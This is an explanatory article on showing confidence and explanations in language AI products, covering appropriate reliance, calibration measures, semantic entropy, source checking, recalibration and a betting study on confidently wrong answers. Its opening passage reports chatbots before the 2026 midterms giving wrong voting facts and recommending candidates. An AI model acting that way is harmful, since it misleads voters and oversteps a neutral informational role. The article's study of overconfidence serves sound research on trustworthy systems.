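# Showing confidence and explanations in language AI products so that users trust them appropriately

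## What does appropriate trust in a language tool mean, and how is it measured?

Language tools, such as chatbots, search assistants, translators and coding assistants, are products built on language models, which are programs that learn patterns from very large amounts of text and use them to write text. A language model can produce a wrong answer as fluently as a right one, so the wording alone gives users little help in judging whether an answer is correct. Designers can add information to the answer, such as how sure the system is, an explanation, or the sources behind it. This is called transparency, and its usual aim is appropriate trust, which means trust that matches how reliable the system actually is. Engineers and psychologists began studying this before chatbots existed, in work on autopilots, ships' navigation systems and factory controllers, and much of the vocabulary comes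 from that research.

Before the US midterm elections of November 2026, millions of Americans turned to chatbots for election information. Chatbots were getting voting facts wrong and recommending candidates, according to *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (McQue, 2026). Suppose a voter asks a chatbot for the last day to register and gets one confident sentence in reply. If one in ten such answers is wrong, a voter who accepts them all will act on a wrong answer about one time in ten, while a voter who rejects them all loses nine correct answers for each wrong one avoided.

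Confidence scores and explanations do not always point users to the right answer. In *AI, Take the Wheel*, Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026) ran a quiz tournament in which teams of experienced trivia players agreed on an answer and then saw the answers of two AI systems, each with a confidence score and a short explanation. One question asked for the element midway between boron and fluorine in the periodic table. The team answered nitrogen. One system gave carbon at 93% confidence, with reasoning that was correct except for an arithmetic slip at the end. The other gave nitrogen at 87%. The players kept nitrogen, which was right, and would have lost the points if they had followed the more confident system.

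### Trust is an attitude, reliance an act

*Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a review that researchers on AI advice still cite for its definitions, describes trust as "the attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" when the situation is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. Reliance is what the person then does with the system or its answer. Lee and See borrow a model from social psychology in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour if circumstances allow. Because trust is an attitude, other factors can intervene before it leads to reliance. An operator may trust a controller but lack the time to switch it on, and someone sure of their own skill may ignore a system they trust.

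People can also rely on advice from a source they do not trust. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, give the example of a customer who does not trust a bank adviser but still concludes that following the advice is the best option available. For language models, Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, list saving time and reducing workload among the motives that can lead people to rely on a system regardless of how they feel about it. Answers to a trust questionnaire are therefore weak evidence of whether people will rely on a system.

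Lee and See's central idea is that trust should match the automation's capability. Overtrust, which is trust that exceeds what the automation can do, leads to misuse. Their examples include the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, which drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground because its crew failed to step in after the navigation system malfunctioned. When trust falls short of capability, the resulting distrust leads to disuse, as when operators in some paper mills rejected automated controllers that could have helped them. Lee and See therefore advise designers to aim for "appropriate trust not greater trust."

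Trust that matches a tool's capability only on average is not enough, and Lee and See add two properties. Resolution is how finely a person's trust distinguishes more capable from less capable automation. Specificity is how closely trust is tied to a particular function or moment. A chatbot user with high specificity might accept a summary of a supplied document but look up every date the chatbot gives from memory. Lee and See also sort the information that trust can be based on into performance (how well the automation does), process (how it works) and purpose (what its designers meant it for). A confidence figure on a chatbot's answer concerns performance, and an explanation concerns process.

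Reliance is behaviour, so researchers can measure it by comparing what users do with whether the system's answers were correct. *Appropriate reliance* is accepting the system's right answers and rejecting its wrong ones. Accepting a wrong answer is *overreliance*, and rejecting a right one is *underreliance*. Two measures show how close a user comes to appropriate reliance. *Agreement with correct advice* is the share of the system's right answers that the user adopts, and *error recovery* is the share of its wrong answers that the user replaces with the right one. Error recovery is harder than rejection, since someone may notice that a translation is wrong but be unable to produce a better one.

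Schemmer and colleagues count reliance as appropriate only when the human and AI together perform better than either does alone, a demanding standard called *complementary performance*. They also cite an older view, from research on automation, that someone who is right half the time should always follow a machine that is right 99% of the time. That person would then be right 99% of the time, but this would not count as complementary performance because the pair would do no better than the machine alone.

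### Two users who accept the same number of answers

Suppose an assistant answers 100 questions and gets 80 right. Two people use it.

| | User A | User B |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted (of 80) | 64 | 78 |
| Wrong answers accepted (of 20) | 16 | 2 |
| Total accepted | 80 | 80 |
| Agreement with correct advice | 80% | 97.5% |
| Share of wrong answers accepted | 80% | 10% |

Both users accept 80 answers, so a product dashboard that tracks acceptance would show them as identical. A questionnaire could easily do the same, because both users might report fairly high trust. Each would be justified, since the assistant is right four times out of five. But user A accepts four in five of the right answers and four in five of the wrong ones, as would be expected from accepting answers at random, while user B can tell right answers from wrong ones. In Lee and See's terms, both users have a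 sensible overall level of trust, but only B's trust follows the differences between cases.

Error recovery also depends on what users put in place of the answers they reject. User B rejects 18 of the 20 wrong answers. If B knows the right answer to 12 of those 18, B's error recovery is 12 out of 20, or 60%. User A rejects only four wrong answers, so A's error recovery cannot be higher than 20%.

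User A's habit also lowers accuracy. A accepts 80 of every 100 answers from a system that is right 80% of the time, and 16 of the 20 answers A rejects are right. A would have to answer more than 16 of those 20 questions correctly unaided to do better than by accepting everything. Schemmer and colleagues state the general rule that if people can't detect a pattern in a system's errors, the best policy is to always follow the system when it is more accurate than they are on average, and never when it is less accurate.

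If reliance is scored by outcome, a person who accepts a wrong answer has overrelied by definition, even if nobody could have spotted the error from what was on the screen. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) addresses this problem by comparing people with a rational decision-maker who faces the same task. It separates the shortfall caused by following the system too often or too seldom from the shortfall caused by failing to tell the available signals apart. This distinction matters for design because a user who follows the system too often may need a reminder of its error rate, whereas a user who cannot tell cases apart needs better information about each answer, or help in reading it.

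### Calibration and discrimination

The most direct information of that sort is confidence, the system's estimate of how likely its answer is to be right. Users need these estimates to have two properties, calibration and discrimination, regardless of how the system produces them.

In machine learning, *calibration* is the match between a system's stated confidence and the share of its answers that are right at that confidence. Lee and See use the same word to describe a person's trust. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, give the example of 100 predictions, each made with a confidence of 0.8. If the system is calibrated, 80 of them should be right. Perfect calibration requires this match at every level of confidence.

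No finite test can check every level, so researchers group the answers into bins, for example ten bins covering 0 to 10%, 10 to 20% and so on. In each bin they compare the average confidence with the share of answers that were right. The *expected calibration error* (ECE) is the average of these gaps, with each bin weighted by the number of answers in it:

ECE = Σₘ (|Bₘ| / n) × |acc(Bₘ) − conf(Bₘ)|

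Here n is the number of answers, |Bₘ| is the number in bin m, acc(Bₘ) is the share of those answers that are right, and conf(Bₘ) is their average confidence. A perfectly calibrated system scores 0. For high-risk uses, Guo and colleagues also describe a maximum calibration error, which is the largest gap between accuracy and confidence in any bin instead of the average gap.

*Discrimination* is the degree to which confidence is higher on right answers than on wrong ones. A common measure is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, counting a tie as half. A value of 0.5 means that confidence separates right from wrong answers no better than a coin toss, and 1 means that every right answer has higher confidence than every wrong one.

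A system can have either calibration or discrimination without the other. Suppose an assistant displays "80%" on every answer and is right 80% of the time. All its answers fall into one bin, where average confidence equals accuracy, so the ECE is exactly 0. Its discrimination is 0.5, because every comparison is a tie. The label is accurate but doesn't help users spot errors, so a user with time to check only ten answers has no basis for choosing which ten. User A could learn the overall error rate from this display, but it would not make A like user B.

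A second assistant might also be right on 80 of 100 questions but display 60% confidence on every right answer and 50% on every wrong one. The gap is 40 points on 80 answers and 50 points on 20, so the ECE is 0.42, which is very poor. But its discrimination is perfect, so a user who learned to check everything marked 50% would find every error. Engineers could fix this assistant's calibration by relabelling its scores, but relabelling can't make the constant 80% distinguish right answers from wrong ones, because every answer has the same score.

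A product team might realistically hope for an assistant between these two. Suppose that, out of 100 answers, it marks half as 90% confident and gets 45 right, and marks the other half as 70% confident and gets 35 right. Overall accuracy is still 80% and the ECE is still 0, but discrimination is about 0.66, and 15 of the 20 errors are in the half marked 70%. ECE alone would not distinguish this assistant from the one with the constant label.

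A bin's average can also hide miscalibration on particular topics. If the constant "80%" covers medical questions, on which the system is right 60% of the time, and an equal number of geography questions, on which it is always right, the ECE for the pooled questions is still 0, but people asking about medicine see a figure 20 points too high.

A system's confidence may seem to discriminate well between right and wrong answers over a whole test because the system is very sure of easy questions that people could have answered themselves. Users need a signal for the cases where the system's answer differs from their own. In the tournament that Gor and colleagues ran, picking the answer by the AI's reported confidence performed close to chance in those cases. The nitrogen question, with 93% confidence on the wrong answer and 87% on the right one, fits that pattern. Tests of discrimination should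 therefore report disagreements separately. The tournament's 16 systems ranged in accuracy from about 30% to 80%, and outside participants had built them from models such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so the result is weak evidence of how well the newest models would do.

### The usual experiment and its variant

In most experiments on reliance, participants answer a question twice, first alone and then after seeing the AI's answer, with or without the display being tested. Psychologists call this the judge-advisor design. The first answer shows what a participant would have said without help, so researchers can distinguish people whom the AI led to the right answer from people who already had it.

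Schemmer and colleagues built two measures on this design. *Relative AI reliance* (RAIR) is the share of cases with a wrong first answer and right advice in which the person switched to the right answer. *Relative self-reliance* (RSR) is the share of cases with a right first answer and wrong advice in which the person kept their answer. These are narrower than agreement with correct advice and error recovery, which count all of the system's right or wrong answers, including those that matched the person's first answer. *Knowing About Knowing* (He, Kuiper and Gadiraju, 2023) reports RAIR and RSR alongside two simpler measures. The agreement fraction is the share of final decisions that match the system's, and the switch fraction is the share of initial disagreements in which the person moved to the system's answer. Neither takes account of whether the system was right, so Users A and B would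 have the same agreement fraction.

An experiment by Schemmer and colleagues shows that the finer measures can detect an effect that a trust questionnaire misses. They asked 200 people to judge whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. Each person judged 16 reviews, first alone and then with a classifier's verdict. One group saw only the verdict, while the other also saw highlights on the words that had most influenced it. Average trust on a seven-point questionnaire was practically the same without the highlights (4.45) as with them (4.40). With the highlights, however, RAIR rose from 29.6% to 38.9%, while RSR moved only from 71.9% to 69.5%, a difference well within chance.

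The gain was modest and of borderline statistical significance (p = 0.05). It did not produce complementary performance, because final accuracy with the highlights was 56.3%, not significantly above people's accuracy alone. The choice of reviews also limits how far the results apply to a real product. The classifier was right 86% of the time on its full test, but the researchers picked reviews so that it was wrong on half of those that participants saw. This provided many errors to study, but it also made wariness far more useful than it would be in ordinary use, so the same display might have a different effect at the system's normal error rate.

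The two-step design changes the behavior it is meant to measure. People often open a chatbot because they have no answer yet. Making them commit to one first forces them to think about the question and may make them reluctant to change their answer. The final answer also benefits from a second look. Gor and colleagues argue that recording the first answer isolates the causal effect of the AI, but their teams talked again before giving a final answer. In 5.5% of the cases where neither the team nor the AI systems were right at first, the team still reached the right answer. Some of these corrections may be due more to further discussion than to the AI. A comparison group that took a second look without any AI would separate the two effects.

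In the variant, participants see the question and the AI's answer together and decide once, which is closer to how people use a search assistant or a translator. Researchers can measure how often participants accept right and wrong answers, how accurate their final decisions are and how long they take. But they can't tell, for any single question, whether a participant who ended with the right answer needed the AI, or whether one who ended with the wrong answer was misled or would have erred anyway. A separate group that works without AI gives an average for comparison, which is enough to test for complementary performance but not to compute RAIR or RSR.

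Both designs assume that people see the answer before they decide. Gor and colleagues also studied delegation, in which people let a system act without first seeing its output. On some questions, an AI teammate could buzz in with an answer, and a wrong answer could lose the team points. The humans could mute the AI in advance. Eight of the nine teams scored more per game by muting than they would have by leaving their AI teammates active. But 73% of the muting decisions came later than they would have with perfect foresight, often after the AI had already lost the team points. The players had to judge the AI by its general record because they couldn't see its answer before deciding, so a confidence score attached to each answer would have come too late to help them.

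### How much of this researchers have measured

Few studies measure appropriate reliance on AI directly. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, searched two large databases for work published since 2018 and got 729 results. Only 22 were full, peer-reviewed studies with human participants and an objective measure of appropriate reliance. Twenty of these used novices, mostly online crowd workers, and only two used domain experts or regular users of the kind of system being studied. Twenty used the two-step design and four used the single-step design, with some using both. Seven tested simulated AI instead of a working system.

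The review excluded studies that measured only agreement, switching or accuracy, and Raees and Papangelis acknowledge that its search terms may have missed work filed under "appropriate trust". The small total therefore means that few studies can distinguish user A from user B, not that nobody has studied reliance.

Those few do not agree on a formula either. About half check whether each final answer is correct, and most of the rest use RAIR and RSR. "Overreliance" can also refer to different quantities. One formula in the review counts the times people changed a right first answer to a wrong one because of the AI, and divides by all initial disagreements. Suppose user A, who accepted 16 of 20 wrong answers, had started with the right answer on six of those 16 and had initially disagreed with the assistant 30 times in all. A's overreliance is then 6 out of 30, or 20%, by this formula, but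 80% when measured as the share of wrong answers accepted. Two studies could report these different figures for the same behaviour, so readers need to check the denominator before comparing results.

Raees and Papangelis found mixed evidence on what improves reliance, with positive effects in seven studies, negative effects in five, and no explicit effect in six. The positive group includes second opinions and cognitive forcing, which means designs that make people think before they accept the AI's answer. Explanations by example, explanations that highlight influential features, and displays of the AI's uncertainty are listed under "no effect", though the entry for uncertainty rests on a single study. The tally counts studies without regard to the size of their effects, and it groups circumstances such as task difficulty with features that a designer could build. It is good evidence that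 no display works reliably everywhere, but it gives designers little basis for choosing one.

The larger gap for language tools is that most of the 22 studies asked people to accept or reject a classification with a known right answer, such as whether to approve a loan or which species of bird a photograph shows. Raees and Papangelis note that generative AI often has no single right answer and may need other measures. Ibrahim and colleagues make the same point about replies that are partly correct or a matter of opinion. They cite the lawyers who filed a court brief containing six case citations that a language model had invented. A lawyer who kept the sound paragraphs of such a document and struck out the false citations would have neither accepted nor rejected it as a whole. Scoring each claim separately would capture these edits, but someone would have to decide what counts as a claim,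 check each one, and judge how much more an invented precedent matters than a wrong page number.

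## Where does a language model's confidence come from?

When an assistant displays "90% sure", the figure may come from any of several methods. Developers can read the probabilities the model assigned to its own words, ask the model to state a number, sample several answers and measure how much they agree, or check the answer against sources. Only checking sources uses evidence from outside the model, so it can reveal a wrong answer that the model gives every time.

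### Probabilities of words

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it assigns a probability to every token that could come next, and the software picks one. Obtaining these probabilities takes no extra computation because the model already computes them to write. But developers can use them only if the provider releases them, and *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) notes that providers of the leading commercial models often don't.

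Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, needed a score for each word of a medical answer. A model may split "uncertainty" into "un", "certain" and "ty", so they averaged the logarithms of the three probabilities and computed:

uncertainty of the word = 1 − exp(average log probability)

Suppose a word is split into three pieces with probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.8. Their natural logs are −0.105, −0.693 and −0.223, which average −0.341. The exponential of that is 0.71, so the word's uncertainty is 0.29. Multiplying the probabilities would give 0.36, and words would look more doubtful just because they have more pieces.

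The same average can score a whole answer, but one doubtful word among many certain ones barely lowers the score. If 20 tokens each have a probability of 0.99 and the token for the day in a date has 0.3, the answer still scores 0.94.

A low score may also mean only that another phrasing was possible. Asked for the capital of France, a model might begin its answer with "Paris" with probability 0.4, "It's" with 0.35 and "France's" with 0.25, but name Paris in every case. The word "Paris" then scores 0.4 even though the model would not have named any other city. In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) compared a measure built on the probabilities of exact wordings with one that groups answers by meaning. Across 30 combinations of tasks and models of that period, the first had a discrimination of 0.69 and the second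 0.79.

### Stated confidence

The simplest way to get a confidence score is to ask the model for one. For each multiple-choice question, ffrench-Constant and colleagues asked for an answer and a probability from 0 to 100, where 25 meant a pure guess among four options. This method works with any model and needs only one response, but the model generates the number as text, so it can depend on how the request is phrased. A variant called P(True) asks the model whether an answer is correct and uses the probability it assigns to the token "true" as the confidence score.

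A model's confidence in an answer also depends on who appears to have written it. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, showed six openly downloadable models the same answers, presented either as the model's own or as the user's. Average confidence was higher for answers presented as the model's own, by 16 points with P(True), 18 points with stated percentages and 27 points on a verbal scale from "very low" to "very high". A developer can therefore reduce overconfidence without retraining the model by presenting its answer as the user's before asking for a rating. The experiment asked about all four options of each question, three of them wrong, so the effect may differ for the single answer a product would show.

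Developers can also train a model to predict its own accuracy. *LLMs Learn Different Forms of Metacognition* (Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer, 2026) tested this with ten open models on factual multiple-choice questions. On questions close to the training data, the trained confidence followed actual accuracy. In other domains it followed consistency, meaning how strongly the model favoured one answer over the others, whether or not that answer was right.

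### Agreement between samples

Sampling measures consistency directly. Models usually pick tokens with some randomness, so the same question can produce different answers. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of a model asked for the target of the drug Sotorasib, which sometimes named the right protein variant, KRAS G12C, and sometimes the wrong one, G12D. They call such arbitrary errors confabulations and designed *semantic entropy* to detect them:

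1. Ask the model the same question several times, for example ten.
2. Put two answers in the same group if each entails the other, so that neither could be true without the other. A language model or a smaller program trained to judge entailment makes this decision.
3. Let p be each group's share of the answers, and compute H = −Σ p log p.

Suppose the voter who wants the registration deadline gets 5 October in seven samples, 12 October in two and 19 October in one. "The fifth of October" counts as the same answer as "5 October", so there are three groups:

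H = −(0.7 ln 0.7 + 0.2 ln 0.2 + 0.1 ln 0.1) = 0.250 + 0.322 + 0.230 ≈ 0.80 nats

Entropy calculated with the natural logarithm is measured in nats. It would be 0 if all ten answers matched and ln 10, or about 2.30 nats, if all ten differed. *Evaluating Escalation Signals for LLM Routing* (Pishehvar, Morandi and Viswanathan, 2026) divides the entropy by that maximum to get a score between 0 and 1. The score in this example is 0.35.

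Entropy is calculated for the question as a whole, so it is 0.80 whether the product displays 5 October or 19 October, which only one sample gave. To score the displayed answer itself, a team can use the share of samples in its group, here 70% for 5 October, though 70% agreement need not mean a 70% chance of being right. Grouping can also separate answers that most readers would consider consistent. Farquhar and colleagues found a case where some samples gave "1 October 1998" and others just "1998". The full date entails the year but not the reverse, so the method counted the two as disagreeing.

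Generating ten samples also takes about ten times as much computation as generating one, not counting the grouping. A good result on a test set may also have a simpler explanation. Pishehvar and colleagues found that semantic entropy picked out a small model's mistakes on school maths problems with a discrimination of 0.87. It also did well on a set of artificial arithmetic problems, but a rule that only counted the digits and operations in the question did equally well without running a model.

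The most serious weakness of semantic entropy is that it misses errors the model makes consistently. If all ten samples name the same wrong deadline, they form one group with p = 1, so the entropy is 0, just as it would be if they all named the right one. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) tested semantic entropy on questions about common misconceptions, which models tend to repeat with confidence, and found discrimination of only 0.58. Results from Yax and colleagues suggest that trained self-assessment has the same weakness outside the topics it was trained on.

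### Checking against sources

Checking an answer against a source can catch an error that the model makes consistently, because the source doesn't depend on the model's memory. Software can split the answer into claims, search for a passage on each, and check whether the passage supports the claim, contradicts it or does neither. If the election office's page gives 12 October, the software flags an answer of 5 October, even if the model gave that date in every sample.

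Software can also search for relevant documents before the model answers, so that the model can compose its answer from them. This is called retrieval-augmented generation. *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* recommends using a pre-approved set of sources, which lets a medical AI assistant decline to answer when the evidence is absent. The same review describes verification prompting, in which the model checks its own draft. Without documents to consult, the model checks the draft using the same learned information that produced it.

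A claim labeled "supported by a source" can still be wrong, for example when an outdated deadline matches an outdated page. The search may also miss the right page, and a claim without support may still be true. The label is therefore not a probability, and to turn it into a confidence figure, a team has to measure how often supported claims are right.

### When an answer holds many claims

A single confidence figure for a long answer is ambiguous because it could refer to the average claim or to the whole answer. If an answer makes ten claims, each with a 95% chance of being right, and errors are independent, the chance that all ten are right is only about 60%. Errors often aren't independent. Chakrabarti (2026), in *Reliability Scales Inversely*, checked claims in long answers against the web and found that an unsupported claim made the next one up to 1.7 times as likely to be unsupported.

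Farquhar and colleagues assessed long answers claim by claim, because whole answers are hard to compare when one biography covers a person's career and a second covers the same person's family. They had GPT-4 write biographies of 21 people and extracted 150 factual claims. For each claim, a model wrote questions to which the claim would be the answer. GPT-4 answered each question three more times, and the researchers used semantic entropy to measure the agreement among those answers and the original claim. They averaged the results over the questions to score the claim.

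Even this misses uncertainty that appears only when claims are compared. In *U-Lens*, Mei, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked 12 regular users to mark whatever seemed uncertain in long answers. One noticed that a text said an object was observed in 1054 but later said it was "first detected" in 1968.

A claim's position in the response also matters. Chakrabarti estimates that, on one test, about 11% of claims from Qwen3-32B, an open model, were unsupported at the start of a response and about 28% by the end. Semantic entropy was the weakest signal of error where errors clustered. In smaller models of the same family, it was about 30% lower on fabrications that immediately followed another fabrication than on the first in a run, although the later ones were almost four times as common. Once a model has written a false premise, the sentences that build on it can look quite certain. The models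 tested had at most 32 billion parameters, so these numbers may not apply to the largest commercial systems.

### What post-training does to calibration

A *base model* has only learned to predict text. Post-training turns it into an assistant. The model is first trained on example answers and then, usually, with reinforcement learning, which rewards answers that people prefer or that pass an automatic check. Most evidence suggests that post-training makes models worse calibrated, though it also makes them more useful.

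Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues compared the base and post-trained versions of their six models on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, using the probabilities of the answer letters as confidence. Post-training raised accuracy by 3.7 points on average, but it also raised the expected calibration error by 13.1 points. Putting the questions in chat format added another 2.7 points to the error. The increase after post-training varied widely between models. The error rose from 0.06 to 0.11 in Llama 3.1 70B and from 0.06 to 0.42 in Gemma 3 4B.

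A model's confidence comes partly from what its training rewards. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) repeats Kalai and colleagues' argument that most benchmarks give zero both to a wrong answer and to "I don't know". A guess with a 20% chance of being right then scores 0.2 points on average, while abstaining scores nothing. Reinforcement learning that rewards answers for passing automatic correctness checks has a similar effect. In *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026), it improved the reasoning of the open model Qwen3-8B but raised a measure of calibration error from 0.312 to 0.362.

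Changing the reward can prevent this. The *Brier score* is the squared gap between the stated probability p and the outcome, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If the true chance of being right is q, the expected penalty is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p²

The expected Brier penalty has a slope of 2(p − q) with respect to p, where p is the model's stated confidence and q is its probability of being correct. The penalty is therefore smallest when p equals q, and a model can't gain by overstating its confidence. A reward for correctness alone doesn't depend on p. As this predicts, *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) found that, in small open models, correctness-only rewards produced the most overconfidence and Brier rewards produced well-calibrated confidence.

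It is less clear whether calibration reduces accuracy. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* reports that existing calibration methods did. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) reports that, after reinforcement learning, further training on example answers restored reliable confidence and kept the earlier gains.

### How well calibrated are current models?

Measurements of models released in 2026 vary greatly with the questions asked. ffrench-Constant and colleagues gave 15 models 200 private multiple-choice questions. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the best Brier scores, both 0.103, close to the 0.105 of a human volunteer who had internet access and a minute per question. Guessing at random and always stating 25% confidence would score 0.1875. Five of the models did worse than this, and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, also a 2026 model, came last with 0.367. The Brier score depends on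 accuracy as well as calibration, and a quarter of the questions were deliberately unknowable, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a given day. The best models were cautious on these, stating 25% confidence even though they guessed right more often than that.

Models are worse calibrated on much harder questions. Scale Labs' *Humanity's Last Exam* contains 2,500 expert-level questions, and models must state their confidence in each answer. Its calibration error squares the gaps between confidence and accuracy before averaging them, so large gaps count for more than in the ECE. When the test came out, models were right less than 10% of the time, with calibration errors above 80 points. On the current leaderboard, the most accurate model is right 54.8% of the time, with an error of 39. The next two are both right about 46% of the time, but one has an error of 20 and the other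 51, so accuracy is little help in judging which model's stated confidence to believe. Contributors could submit only questions that several leading models had answered wrongly, which makes overconfidence look more common than it would be in everyday use.

The gap between confidence and accuracy is wider still on open research problems. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) asked ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra to list open conjectures in geometry that it estimated it had at least a 50% chance of resolving. Its average estimate for the 87 conjectures that survived an audit was 61.7%, but it resolved only nine (10.3%). Its estimates were better at distinguishing the conjectures it resolved from those it didn't, with a discrimination score of 0.71. The model made these estimates before attempting the problems, so they don't measure its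 confidence in a finished answer. Selecting conjectures with high estimates also favors overestimates.

A low "hallucination rate" is not evidence of good calibration. *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, Artificial Analysis' test of factual recall, defines the rate as wrong answers divided by all responses that were not correct, including refusals. The rate therefore reflects how often a model declines instead of guessing. Gemini 4 Carbon has the lowest rate, 4%, but a small model, LFM3-1.7B, comes third with 8%. Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest accuracy, 79%, and a net score of 67. If that score is the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, the model answered about 12% of the questions incorrectly, which is more than half of those it did not get right.

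### Recalibrating on a product's own data

A product team can correct many of these errors without changing the model. It collects questions like those its users ask, records the system's confidence in each answer, has people mark the answers right or wrong, and fits a rule that maps the old scores to new ones. The simplest rule groups scores into bins. If 65% of answers scored between 90% and 100% were right, the product shows 65% for that range.

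*Platt scaling* fits a smooth curve instead and needs only two parameters. Yeh, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration*, found that it consistently did better than the alternatives they tried, including bins. It has the form

new score = σ(w × logit(old score) + b)

where logit(s) is ln(s / (1 − s)) and σ is the function that reverses it. The labelled answers determine w and b. With w = 0.5 and b = −0.5, for instance, a stated 99% becomes 86%, 90% becomes 65%, and 60% becomes 43%.

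As long as w is positive, the order of the scores stays the same, so discrimination doesn't change. This is why the conjecture scores were of some use even though they were too high. The model resolved four of the 17 problems it had rated at 75% or higher, and five of the other 70. Recalibration could lower such scores to realistic levels, but nine successes are too few to fit a curve reliably. Even in a bin of 100 labelled answers, an observed accuracy of 80% has a margin of error of about eight points either way.

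The correction is reliable only for the mix of questions it was fitted to. A team should check each topic separately, set aside some labelled answers for testing, and refit the correction when the provider updates the model.

### From scores to words

Products often express confidence in words, which can be chosen by two standards. *Linguistic calibration* matches the words to how often the statements are true. If readers take "probably" to mean about 70%, about 70% of the statements marked "probably" should be true. *Faithful expression of uncertainty* matches the words to the model's internal signal, such as how much its sampled answers agree.

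Faithful expression and linguistic calibration can lead to different answers to the voter's question. With seven of ten samples giving 5 October, "probably 5 October" is faithful. But if labelled data show that answers with this much agreement are right only half the time, a linguistically calibrated answer would be weaker, such as "it may be 5 October". If all ten samples agree on a wrong date, the faithful answer states it without a hedge. Faithful expression needs no labelled answers, so it can be used where nobody has checked the facts, but any flaws in the confidence signal carry over into the wording.

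Yeh and colleagues built a system for linguistic calibration. It scores an answer, corrects the score with Platt scaling, looks up hedging phrases that convey about that level of confidence, and has a language model rewrite the answer with them. Readers interpret the same phrase differently, so the lookup table stores a spread of probabilities for each phrase instead of one number. On questions like those used for fitting, the method reduced calibration error by up to 58%. The ratings behind the table came from language models rather than people, so a team would still need to check how its own users read "probably". Yeh and colleagues use "faithfulness" in a different sense, to mean how little the truth would surprise a reader who believed the stated confidence. Their system can start from word probabilities or from agreement between samples, so a team can correct the model's internal signal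 against labelled answers before choosing the words.

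## What happens to trust when a system is confidently wrong?

Recalibration brings a system's confidence closer to its accuracy on average, but it can't prevent every confident mistake. The raw scores can also be far too high. In the four-option test by Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues, a model's confidence in the options should have totaled 100%, but the average total was roughly 198% to 315% when the models rated the options as their own answers. Anyone who uses such a system long enough will see a high score on a wrong answer, and designers need to know how seeing one affects a person's use of later answers.

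### Betting on a simulated assistant

Dhuliawala, Zouhar and colleagues (2023), in *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty*, studied this with a betting game. They told online participants that they would evaluate a question-answering system. The system was a simulation that drew its right and wrong answers, and its confidence in each, at random from fixed distributions. Each participant went through 60 questions in the same four steps:

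1. Read a question, the system's answer and its confidence as a percentage.
2. Decide whether the answer is right or wrong.
3. Bet between 0 and 10 cents on that decision.
4. See whether the system was right, and win or lose the bet.

The researchers had first tried real trivia questions, but participants looked up the answers to win more money. They switched to questions about invented facts with key information missing, so the confidence score was the only useful clue.

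A control group of 39 people saw only ordinary answers, which were right 70% of the time and had higher confidence when they were right. A second group, of 30 people, saw ten ordinary answers, then five wrong ones with confidence between 70% and 100%, then 45 more ordinary ones. A third group, of 40 people, saw the same pattern, except that the five answers in the middle were right and had confidence between 10% and 40%.

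After the five confidently wrong answers, participants bet 5 cents on average, compared with 7 cents in the control group. They were right in 78% of their verdicts, compared with 89% in the control group. (The 78% probably includes the five misleading questions, because accuracy on later questions was higher.) A separate analysis compared each person's bets before and after the bad answers and found a drop of 1.4 cents. Unconfidently right answers lowered bets less, but still by a statistically significant amount. The two kinds of error differed less in their effect on winnings. Participants went on to win 4.0 cents per question after the confidently wrong answers and 4.2 after the unconfidently right ones, compared with 5.2 in the control group.

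The researchers then varied the number of confidently wrong answers:

| Confidently wrong answers | Winnings from question 19 on (cents) | Average bet up to question 40 (cents) | Right verdicts up to question 40 | Average bet after question 40 (cents) | Right verdicts after question 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 207 | 6.6 | 92% | 6.8 | 92% |
| 1 | 188 | 6.2 | 87% | 6.4 | 88% |
| 3 | 193 | 5.9 | 84% | 5.9 | 82% |
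| 5 | 158 | 5.4 | 86% | 5.3 | 90% |
| 7 | 147 | 5.5 | 80% | 5.5 | 86% |
| 9 | 118 | 5.6 | 72% | 5.8 | 84% |

A single bad answer had no clear effect on bets (an estimated drop of 0.5 cents, p = 0.24), but three or more clearly lowered them. Increasing the number beyond five did not lower bets further, but it did lower winnings further.

In the group with five bad answers, people relearned how to tell the system's right answers from its wrong ones, but their bets stayed low. Their share of correct verdicts rose from 86% to 90%, close to the control group's 92%, while their average bet barely changed, going from 5.4 cents to 5.3.

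By a rough calculation, this caution cost them about 1.2 cents per question over the last 20 questions. Someone who bets b cents and is right with probability a wins b × (2a − 1) cents on average. That gives 6.8 × 0.84 = 5.7 cents per question for the control group and 5.3 × 0.80 = 4.2 for the group with five bad answers. If that group had bet as much as the control group, it would have won about 5.4 cents. So about four fifths of the shortfall came from smaller bets, and the rest from worse judgement.

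The other groups fit this pattern less well. Among people who saw three bad answers, verdicts did not recover. Those who saw nine were right only 72% of the time at first, so misjudged answers account for much of their loss. Each group had between 27 and 39 people, so differences of a few points may be due to chance.

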